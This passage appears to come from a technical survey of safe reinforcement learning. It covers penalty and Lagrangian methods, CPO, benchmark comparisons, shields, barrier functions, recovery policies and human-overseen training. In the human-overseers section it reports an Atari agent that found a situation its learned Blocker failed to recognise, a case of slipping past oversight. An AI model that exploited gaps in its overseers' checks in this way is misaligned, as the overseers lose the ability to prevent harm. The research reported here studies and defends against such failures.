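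No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. If the designer adds an extra penalty $\lambda$ for each fall, the ramp is worth $5.6 - 0.05\lambda$, which equals the value of the long route when $\lambda = 32$. The robot always takes the ramp if the penalty is below 32 and never does if it is above 32. At exactly 32, every mixture of routes has the same value, so the robot has no reason to prefer taking the ramp 40% of the time. The right penalty also depends on the other rewards. If the reward for a successful trip down the ramp were 20 instead of 8, the balancing penalty would rise to 260, but the owners' 2% limit would stay the same.

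*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similarly abrupt change in a task called Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot earns rewards for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised reward but left the safe area very often, while with a coefficient of 5 it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

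OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated robot tasks, recommends that designers specify the outcome they want instead of fixing a penalty in advance. For a self-driving car, OpenAI suggests setting an acceptable collision rate and adjusting the penalty for each collision until the car meets that rate. The designer still has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable.

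### What a limit on the average allows

A robot that takes the ramp on 40% of trips falls 20 times in 1,000 trips on average, but more than 20 times in about 44% of such runs. The budget also allows harm to be spread unevenly across a fleet. If four of ten robots always took the ramp and six never did, the fleet would meet the 2% limit, although those four would fall on 5% of their trips.

The limit also applies only to the conditions in which the agent trained. In rain, with $p$ at 0.10, the same policy falls on 4% of trips, and an attacker who corrupts the robot's observations can also make the policy exceed the limit.

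*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) mentions three alternatives to a limit on expected cost: chance, almost-sure and per-step constraints. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds the budget. An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within budget in every run, apart from events of probability zero. A per-step constraint limits the cost at each step separately. The table applies each type to the delivery robot.

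| Constraint | Limit on falls | Robot's policy | Return per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 20 in 1,000 trips on average | Ramp on 40% of trips | 4.64 |
| Chance | At most 20 in 1,000 trips, with 95% probability | Ramp on 28% of trips, if it keeps no count of falls | 4.45 |
| Almost-sure | Never more than 20 in 1,000 trips | Ramp until the twentieth fall, then the long route | 4.64 |
| Per-step | No more than a 2% risk on the chosen route | Never the ramp | 4.00 |

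The almost-sure limit doesn't reduce this robot's performance on average, because it can expect about 400 trips down the ramp before its twentieth fall. But the robot has to count its falls, and it needs a completely safe route to switch to. Many agents have no such option, such as a car on a motorway, which can't simply stop when it reaches its collision limit.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method uses a penalty but adjusts it during training. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the method looks for a solution to

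$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\big[J_C(\pi) - d\big].$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is called the multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records rewards and costs.
2. In the policy step, the algorithm updates the policy to increase $J - \lambda J_C$, usually with PPO.
3. In the multiplier step, it changes $\lambda$ to $\max\big(0,\, \lambda + \eta\,[J_C - d]\big)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

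The multiplier therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the delivery robot updates $\lambda$ after every 1,000 trips, with $\eta = 100$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0. At first it takes the ramp on every trip and exceeds the budget by 0.03, so $\lambda$ rises by 3 per round. After 11 rounds, $\lambda$ is 33 and the robot switches to the long route. It stops falling, so $\lambda$ drops by 2 to 31, and the robot returns to the ramp. It keeps switching between the two routes indefinitely. In the long run it spends 40% of rounds on the ramp, so its average rate of falls approaches 2%, but it never settles on the policy of taking the ramp on 40% of trips. In the first 11 rounds it falls about 550 times, against a budget of 220.

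A neural network policy changes more gradually, but its costs can oscillate for a similar reason. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the budget, and by then the penalty is too high. The agent is then overcautious until the multiplier falls. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports cost oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments. Proofs that the Lagrangian method converges don't rule this out. They assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

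### Controlling the multiplier

In control engineering, the multiplier step is an example of integral control, in which the response depends on the accumulated past error. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard device for keeping a quantity near a target:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial\big)$$

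- $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess over the budget, so the penalty responds to a violation immediately.
- $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, kept at zero or above. It removes any violation that would otherwise persist.
- $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise the penalty before the agent reaches its budget.

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

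The proportional term greatly reduced the oscillations on Safety Gym tasks, including some with Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. A large $K_I$ also removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. With the proportional term, the penalty was steadier, so the agent could keep learning to earn rewards. The derivative term kept costs from overshooting the limit in a task where the other versions overshot it.

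The right multiplier still depends on the scale of the rewards, as with the delivery robot's 32 and 260. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical on a simple navigation task whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Trust-region methods

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy within budget during training. It restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that data from the current policy can predict their performance. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

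$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

$A$ is the reward advantage, and $A_C$ is the cost advantage, meaning how much more cost than usual an action leads to. Both averages are over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and $\delta$ limits the size of the step.

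Even an exact solution can exceed the budget, because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. The guarantee is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, in absolute terms. This allowance can be enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If an unsafe state costs 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.07. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. That is correct for the exact update, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

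With neural networks, CPO doesn't solve the problem exactly either:

1. It estimates the current cost, and the gradients of return and cost, from a limited sample of episodes.
2. It treats return and cost as straight-line functions of the network's parameters and the divergence as a quadratic one, then calculates the best step.
3. If no step within the trust region appears to meet the budget, it takes one that only reduces cost.
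4. It shortens the step until the sample estimates satisfy both limits.

Each approximation can break the guarantee. The sample may miss rare costs, and the straight-line estimates become less accurate as the step gets longer. The last step checks only estimates, so the true cost can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues therefore built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon.

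In one set of tests, constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept costs close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. On Ant-Circle, the Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. But *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO also tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. The paper attributes this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint affecting updates only when the policy is already close to the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a variant that first takes a step to improve reward and then moves to the closest policy that meets the constraint.

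### From Safety Gym to CRAX

In Safety Gym, three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects at two levels of difficulty, and they incurred a cost for running into clutter. OpenAI compared PPO and TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. The Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO", which overturned the 2017 result. Achiam co-wrote both papers.

A 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added more tasks and robots, but its simulations are slow. CRAX runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor. According to Tomilin and colleagues, their full comparison took two weeks on one such processor and would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

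The comparison covers seven safe RL methods on eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels, for 24 cases. Each method trained for 500 million steps in each case, with ten random seeds. A method met the budget if its final policies had an average cost below 25 per episode. The table also includes plain PPO, which ignores costs.

| Method | How it handles cost | Cases within budget | Cases with best safe reward | Highest average cost in any case |
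|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 96% | 2 | 25.3 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier set by a PID controller | 79% | 1 | 26.5 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observation | 25% | 1 | 480.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while costs are too high | 71% | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 | 32.5 |
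| CRPO | Switches between improving reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 | 36.3 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget most reliably but rarely had the highest reward. On the middle level of Point Goal, where a simple robot moves between goals while avoiding hazards, it used only 7.3 of its budget of 25 and got a reward of 16.7. P3O got a reward of 64.1 while using 23.4 of the budget, and FOCOPS got 73.3 while using 24.6.

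The percentages exaggerate some differences between methods. P3O exceeded the budget in seven cases, but its average cost was never above 29.0, which could be acceptable if the designer had set the budget with a margin. PPO-Sauté is designed for almost-sure constraints, yet its violations were often many times the budget. Giving an agent a counter of the remaining budget evidently doesn't ensure that it learns to stay within the budget.

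A method can also meet the budget while earning almost no reward. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor. Every method that met the budget earned a reward of 0.1 or less, while plain PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. P3O's reward of 0.1 on this task is counted as one of its eight wins.

The reward rankings depend heavily on the settings. The main comparison lets PPO's probability ratio move by up to 0.3 either way. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced this to 0.1 on the easiest level of Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2 with little change in cost. FOCOPS, which has no such setting, earned 50.3. These tests used only three seeds, but the gain is large enough to cast doubt on the conclusion that PPO-Lagrangian is inherently poor at earning rewards.

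Random variation also makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. On the easiest level of each task, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five, averaged across tasks and methods. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% either side with ten seeds. Much of the earlier evidence came from fewer runs. Stooke and colleagues, for example, averaged over four runs per setting in their main comparisons.

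### Harm during training

An agent that learns in a real building can do most of its harm before it has a final policy. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measured cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t) - d,\, 0\big)\, dt$$

$C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0 means the agent never exceeded its budget, and 1 means its average excess over all of training was as large as the budget. Periods under budget do not cancel out periods over it. The delivery robot that keeps switching routes would score about 0.6 over a long run, even though it falls on an average of 2% of trips.

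They reported this measure for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each task. The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods finished within budget, with average costs between 3.1 and 19.3. During training, however, all except FOCOPS exceeded the budget, and P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. FOCOPS avoided violations but barely learned the task, earning 228 while the other three earned between 1,626 and 2,443.

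P3O learned fastest on average but also had the most violations on almost every task where violations occurred. PPO-PID exceeded the budget less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did so. This supports the case for PID control, although PPO-PID's final policies met the budget less often. A designer training in a simulator may reasonably prefer P3O, but one training on a physical robot has more reason to choose PPO-PID.

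Training can cause harm even when cumulative violation is low, because the measure ignores all harm within the budget. In many tasks, an agent also has to cause some harm to discover what is unsafe. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot hand trained with CPO to turn a pen without dropping it failed 6,667 times on average. In some tests, constrained solvers have done worse than a separate recovery policy that takes over when the agent approaches danger.

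### Learning from images and excessive caution

Most of these agents receive precise readings of their position and surroundings, which a robot with only a camera would lack. Tomilin and colleagues retrained plain PPO and three safe methods on small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy. PPO, which has no safety constraint, failed too, so the constraint was not the cause. On the other three tasks, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the robot than with precise readings, and less still with an external camera. Images also made the budget harder to meet.

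*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested safe RL in six environments built on the video game Doom, where agents see a first-person view. Tasks include collecting useful items without picking up poison and descending a cave without dangerous falls. PPO-PID met the constraints most consistently and most often had the best reward, whereas in CRAX it had the best safe reward in only one of 24 cases. The best method therefore seems to depend on the task and the settings.

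Part of the difficulty is perception. When Tomilin and colleagues gave each type of object in the image its own colour, PPO-PID's reward in a weapon-collecting task rose by 21% with a similar safety cost.

HASARD also includes hard-constraint versions of its environments, in which any violation has immediate consequences. Strict limits can lead an agent to do nothing, since staying still avoids most costs. Even in the standard environments, PPO with costs subtracted from the reward did almost nothing on the hardest level of two tasks. It earned 0.04 on the weapon-collecting task and 0.01 on the item-collecting task, with costs close to zero, while PPO-PID earned 2.78 and 13.51.

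Mani and colleagues studied how this happens in a small grid world where an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode. After early failures, a deep Q-network gave low values to every square, including safe ones, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. It therefore never collected the experience that would have corrected those values. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's observations, it explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

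An agent doesn't usually know how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is, so a second network learns to predict this from the agent's experience. The policy receives the prediction as an extra input. In four simulated tasks, adding this input to existing safe RL methods led to faster learning and fewer violations during training.

Starting with easier tasks can also reduce excessive caution. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID on the hardest level of the item-collecting task for 300 million steps, and it achieved a reward of 6.65 with a cost of 3.89. When they split the same number of steps equally between the three levels, starting with the easiest, it achieved a reward of 18.82 with a cost of 4.90.

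## Blocking dangerous actions with shields, recovery policies and human overseers

A constrained agent usually has to cause some harm before it learns what to avoid. To prevent that harm, engineers can put a separate component between the agent and its environment. At each step the policy proposes an action $a$, the component checks it, and the environment receives

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

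The check $\varphi$ returns 1 for actions it accepts, and $\psi$ supplies a safe replacement for those it rejects. The check works from the first step of training, so even an untrained policy can act safely if the check is right.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares this kind of replacement with projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one, and masking, which lets the policy choose only from safe actions. All three kept the agents safe in tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and plain replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. The safety guarantee requires a check that never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. Such a check needs a model that covers all relevant behavior the real system might show.

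### Shields built from a formal rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, generate the check automatically from a written rule and a simplified model. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The agent tries to save energy within those limits.

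The method has five steps:

1. The designers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". An algorithm converts it into an automaton, a set of states that tracks whether the rule still holds.
2. The designers describe what the environment might do in a second automaton. For the tank, this contains the possible flows.
3. The algorithm combines the two into a game, with 602 states for the tank, in which the environment picks the flows and the shield picks the valve setting.
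4. It finds the winning states, from which the shield can keep to the rule whatever the environment does.
5. During training and use, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The shield therefore acts well before anything goes wrong. It blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also blocks as few actions as possible, forbidding one only if some sequence of events in the model would then break the rule.

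Building each shield took two seconds or less. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance.

These results depend on the model being accurate. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, a valve opened at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. If the model assumed 3 litres per second when the true maximum was 2, the shield would unnecessarily keep the valve shut above 90 litres.

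A shield of this kind blocks any action that could be unsafe, however unlikely that is. It would keep the delivery robot off the ramp at any $p$ above 0, so at the nominal $p$ of 0.05 the robot would give up 1.6 a trip. A probabilistic shield could allow the ramp when the risk is below a chosen level. Krasowski and colleagues put probabilistic methods in a separate category because they can occasionally let unsafe actions through.

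### Control barrier functions

Robots that move continuously often use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is zero or above in a safe set of states and negative outside it. Suppose the state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command to the motors. The command has to satisfy

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big[f(x) + g(x)u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the robot can't leave the safe set.

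The filter picks the command closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$ that satisfies the inequality. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. With a single inequality and no limits on the motors, the answer has a simple form. Let $b = \nabla h(x)\,g(x)$, and let $m$ be the amount by which the proposal falls short of the inequality, or zero if it satisfies it. The filter then applies

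$$u = u_{\text{des}} + \frac{m\, b^\top}{\|b\|^2}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from the edge of a loading dock. If $x$ is its distance from the edge and $u$ its speed towards the edge, then $h = x - 0.5$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the inequality becomes $u \le x - 0.5$. At 2.5 metres the robot may approach at 2 metres per second. At 1 metre, if the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 0.5.

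The filter can fail if its model of the physics is wrong. Suppose a slope carries the robot towards the edge at 0.6 metres per second and the model leaves this out. When the robot reaches the edge, the filter only requires it to reverse at 0.5 metres per second, so it goes over. If the engineers allow for the drift, the limit becomes $u \le x - 1.1$. The robot is then safe on the slope, but on level ground it can't deliver to a point 0.8 metres from the edge, although that point is outside the forbidden zone. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how well the guarantee holds when the model has errors.

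The function can also be unsuitable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the inequality is useless where $b$ is zero, because the command then has no immediate effect on $h$. This would happen at the dock if the motors controlled acceleration instead of speed. A suitable function would have to include speed as well as position, since a fast robot needs more room to stop. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an eight-second simulation with such a function, in which every filtered path avoided a forbidden region that an unfiltered path entered.

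Finding a suitable control barrier function is often hard. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) derive one from a set of states that engineers already know the system can stay inside. One parameter determines how early the filter intervenes. They also train a faster approximation for systems with little computing time, but the safety guarantee covers only the exact version.

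Even a correct filter can stop an agent from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies cases where the filter causes a system to stop at an unwanted point or go in circles indefinitely. These outcomes may be safe, but a person might still have to retrieve the robot.

### Learned critics and recovery policies

When nobody can write down a model, the agent can learn the check from data. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a safety critic to estimate the chance that the agent will eventually violate a constraint:

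$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives less weight to later violations. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is designed only to reduce risk, and the task policy only to earn rewards.

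The critic must learn from examples of violations, so the researchers collected some in advance, for example by steering the agent into obstacles. In a task where a simulated arm pulls one block out of a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the best alternative tested.

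Violations still occurred, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or failed to get the agent out of it.

Errors in the critic, like errors in a model, can allow dangerous actions or block acceptable ones. Suppose the delivery robot's recovery policy takes the long route whenever the critic estimates the chance of a fall on the ramp at above 0.08. A critic trained only on dry days still estimates 0.05 in the rain, so the robot uses the ramp and falls on 10% of trips. If the critic was trained only in the rain, it estimates 0.10 on a dry day, and the robot takes the long route, worth 4, even though the ramp is worth 5.6.

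*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) builds a more pessimistic critic by training an adversary to break the safety rules as often as possible, then using the adversary's value function as the check. The check therefore estimates how much harm would follow if the adversary took over, which can greatly exaggerate the risk from a competent agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that Recovery RL's check can be too strict or too lax when the critic's training data doesn't match the learner's behaviour.

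### Learning to walk on a real robot

Yang and colleagues tested their own recovery method on a real four-legged robot. It uses a simplified model of the robot's physics instead of a learned critic:

1. The learning policy controls the robot until it enters a trigger set, made up of states that are close to a fall but still recoverable.
2. A recovery policy takes over and steadies the robot.
3. The model predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the learning policy resumed control.
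4. The learning policy resumes only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger set. This prevents rapid switching between the two policies.

The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of hardware time. Training also made its gait 34% more energy-efficient, brought its feet 40.9% closer together in a "catwalk" task, and doubled the time it could hop on two legs. In simulation, the method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than competing methods. A few falls are acceptable for a robot of this kind, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable for an aircraft.

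Aviation engineers call such a component run-time assurance and often add further layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft near another. An automatic system would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over.

### Credit for replaced actions

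When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm can credit the result to either the proposed action or the replacement. Suppose the delivery robot proposes the ramp, but its shield sends it on the long route, where it earns 4. If the algorithm records that the long route earned 4, it learns nothing about the proposal, and the robot may keep proposing the ramp. If it records that the ramp earned 4, the two routes seem equally good. This does no harm while the shield is on, but without it the robot might take the ramp. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for the blocked proposal reduces the ramp's recorded value to 3, so the robot learns to choose the long route itself.

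When the recovery policy overrides the agent's proposed action, Recovery RL records the result as if the proposed action had caused it, in effect treating the recovery policy as part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task. Yang and colleagues do the same and add a penalty. Penalties improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' tests, but in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path had a shield and no penalty.

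Policy-gradient methods such as PPO assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, which is false when a recovery policy intervenes. If the recovery policy brakes hard and the episode ends well, PPO makes braking more likely, although its own policy never selected that action. A common correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the action's probability under the learning policy divided by its probability under the recovery policy. For continuous actions, this ratio is undefined if the recovery policy is deterministic, as many controllers are.

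Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the ratio altogether. Their recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region $\mathcal{R}$ around its normal upright posture. The policy gradient then uses only the steps inside that region:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\, s_t \in \mathcal{R}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)\, G\Big]$$

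$J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return when the two policies share control, $\theta$ contains the learning policy's parameters, and $G$ is the return of the whole episode. The formula works because the recovery policy's action probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. $G$ still includes the results of each recovery, so the agent can learn from the consequences of leaving the safe region.

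The gradient improves how the two policies perform together, so the agent might still rely on the recovery policy. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the agent to imitate that policy's successful recoveries. The safe region grows during training, giving the agent more freedom as it improves.

### SafeExplorer against constrained solvers

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on simulated HalfCheetah, Ant and four-legged Unitree Go1 robots. The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten runs, with the final reward on Ant in the last column. The researchers adapted two of the competing methods, Recovery RL and the method of Yang and colleagues, to PPO, so the results for these two may not reflect the original methods.

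| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Yang and colleagues, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

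SafeExplorer earned more reward than both constrained solvers on every robot, but Go1 was the only robot on which it had clearly fewer falls than both. On Go1, the robot trained with Constrained Policy Optimization still fell in about 96% of episodes at the end of training, against a limit of 5%. Both solvers stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy.

The comparison favours SafeExplorer because it starts with a trained recovery policy, which the constrained solvers lack. When Daneshmand and colleagues included the falls from training that policy, the ratio of plain PPO's falls to SafeExplorer's dropped from 255 to 21.3 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. These ratios imply that SafeExplorer fell roughly 180, 18,800 and 6,200 times in total, far more than either constrained solver on HalfCheetah and Ant. It kept its lead over them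 only on Go1. The extra falls would matter less if engineers trained the recovery policy in a simulator or reused it for several tasks.

The quality of the recovery policy also matters. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. SafeExplorer still reached the researchers' reward target in all ten runs, while versions that did not limit imitation to successful recoveries reached it in at most two. The agent earned a reward of 3,124 with the recovery policy switched off after training, so it had mostly learned to stay upright without help. But on another robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the agent from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

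### Human overseers

A person can check an agent's actions when no model or recovery policy is available. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over.

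The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong, it also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing catastrophes.

Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them still caused them occasionally. In Pong, this was probably because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent stopped making a mistake, it was no longer penalized for it, and further training could make the mistake likely again. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

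Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay that level and score more points. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a situation that the Blocker failed to recognise. The agent had in effect found an adversarial example by trial and error. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

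The time a person has to spend watching is roughly

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about four and a half hours. A more careful agent would take much longer to supervise because it would provide fewer examples. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

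Later methods reduce this labour. Recovery RL replaces continuous watching with a set of violations recorded in advance, which people can stage deliberately. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that, for tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn, a person could be called when the critic's risk estimate is high. Other researchers, including Kelly and colleagues in 2019 and Spencer and colleagues in 2020, have trained agents directly on human interventions. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, such methods either imitate whoever intervened or discard the steps where they intervened. They think their rule of imitating only successful interventions should also help with human overseers, but they have not tested it with people.

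Saunders and colleagues also proposed that the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar, safe situations and return when the agent approaches something new. To prevent every catastrophe, the system would have to recognise each new danger in time to block the action or call the overseer back.

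## Exploring only where a learned model predicts safety

An agent that only enters states its data already predict to be safe doesn't need to recognise every new danger. It can start in a few states that its designers know to be safe, take measurements there, and move outwards only as far as its predictions allow.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe a version for a planetary rover. The rover knows which grid cell each move leads to, but not which cells are safe. Each cell $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, based for instance on its slope, and is safe if $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. Exploration repeats five steps:

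1. The agent fits a model to its measurements, which gives a lower limit $l(s)$ and an upper limit $u(s)$ for each cell's safety value.
2. It certifies the cells that are safe even on the pessimistic estimate, the lower limit.
3. It drops any certified cell that it can't reach from the previous safe set, or from which it can't return through certified cells.
4. Among the remaining cells, it looks for those next to a cell that might be safe according to the upper limits. It travels to the one with the widest interval and takes a measurement.
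5. It updates the model and the safe set.

When every interval in the safe set is narrow enough, the agent stops exploring and collects rewards without leaving the set.

The agent must be able to return because it could otherwise get stuck in a safe state. A delivery robot might roll down a steep ramp to a level landing and be unable to climb back up. The landing is safe, but if none of its other exits is certified as safe, the robot has to stay there or risk an uncertified exit.

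### Gaussian processes

Most methods of this kind get their intervals from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown function at every point. Its kernel $k(s,s')$ specifies how closely the values at two points are related, and usually falls with distance. After a set of measurements $y$, the predictions are

$$\mu_n(s) = \mu_0(s) + k_n(s)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(y - \mu_0),$$

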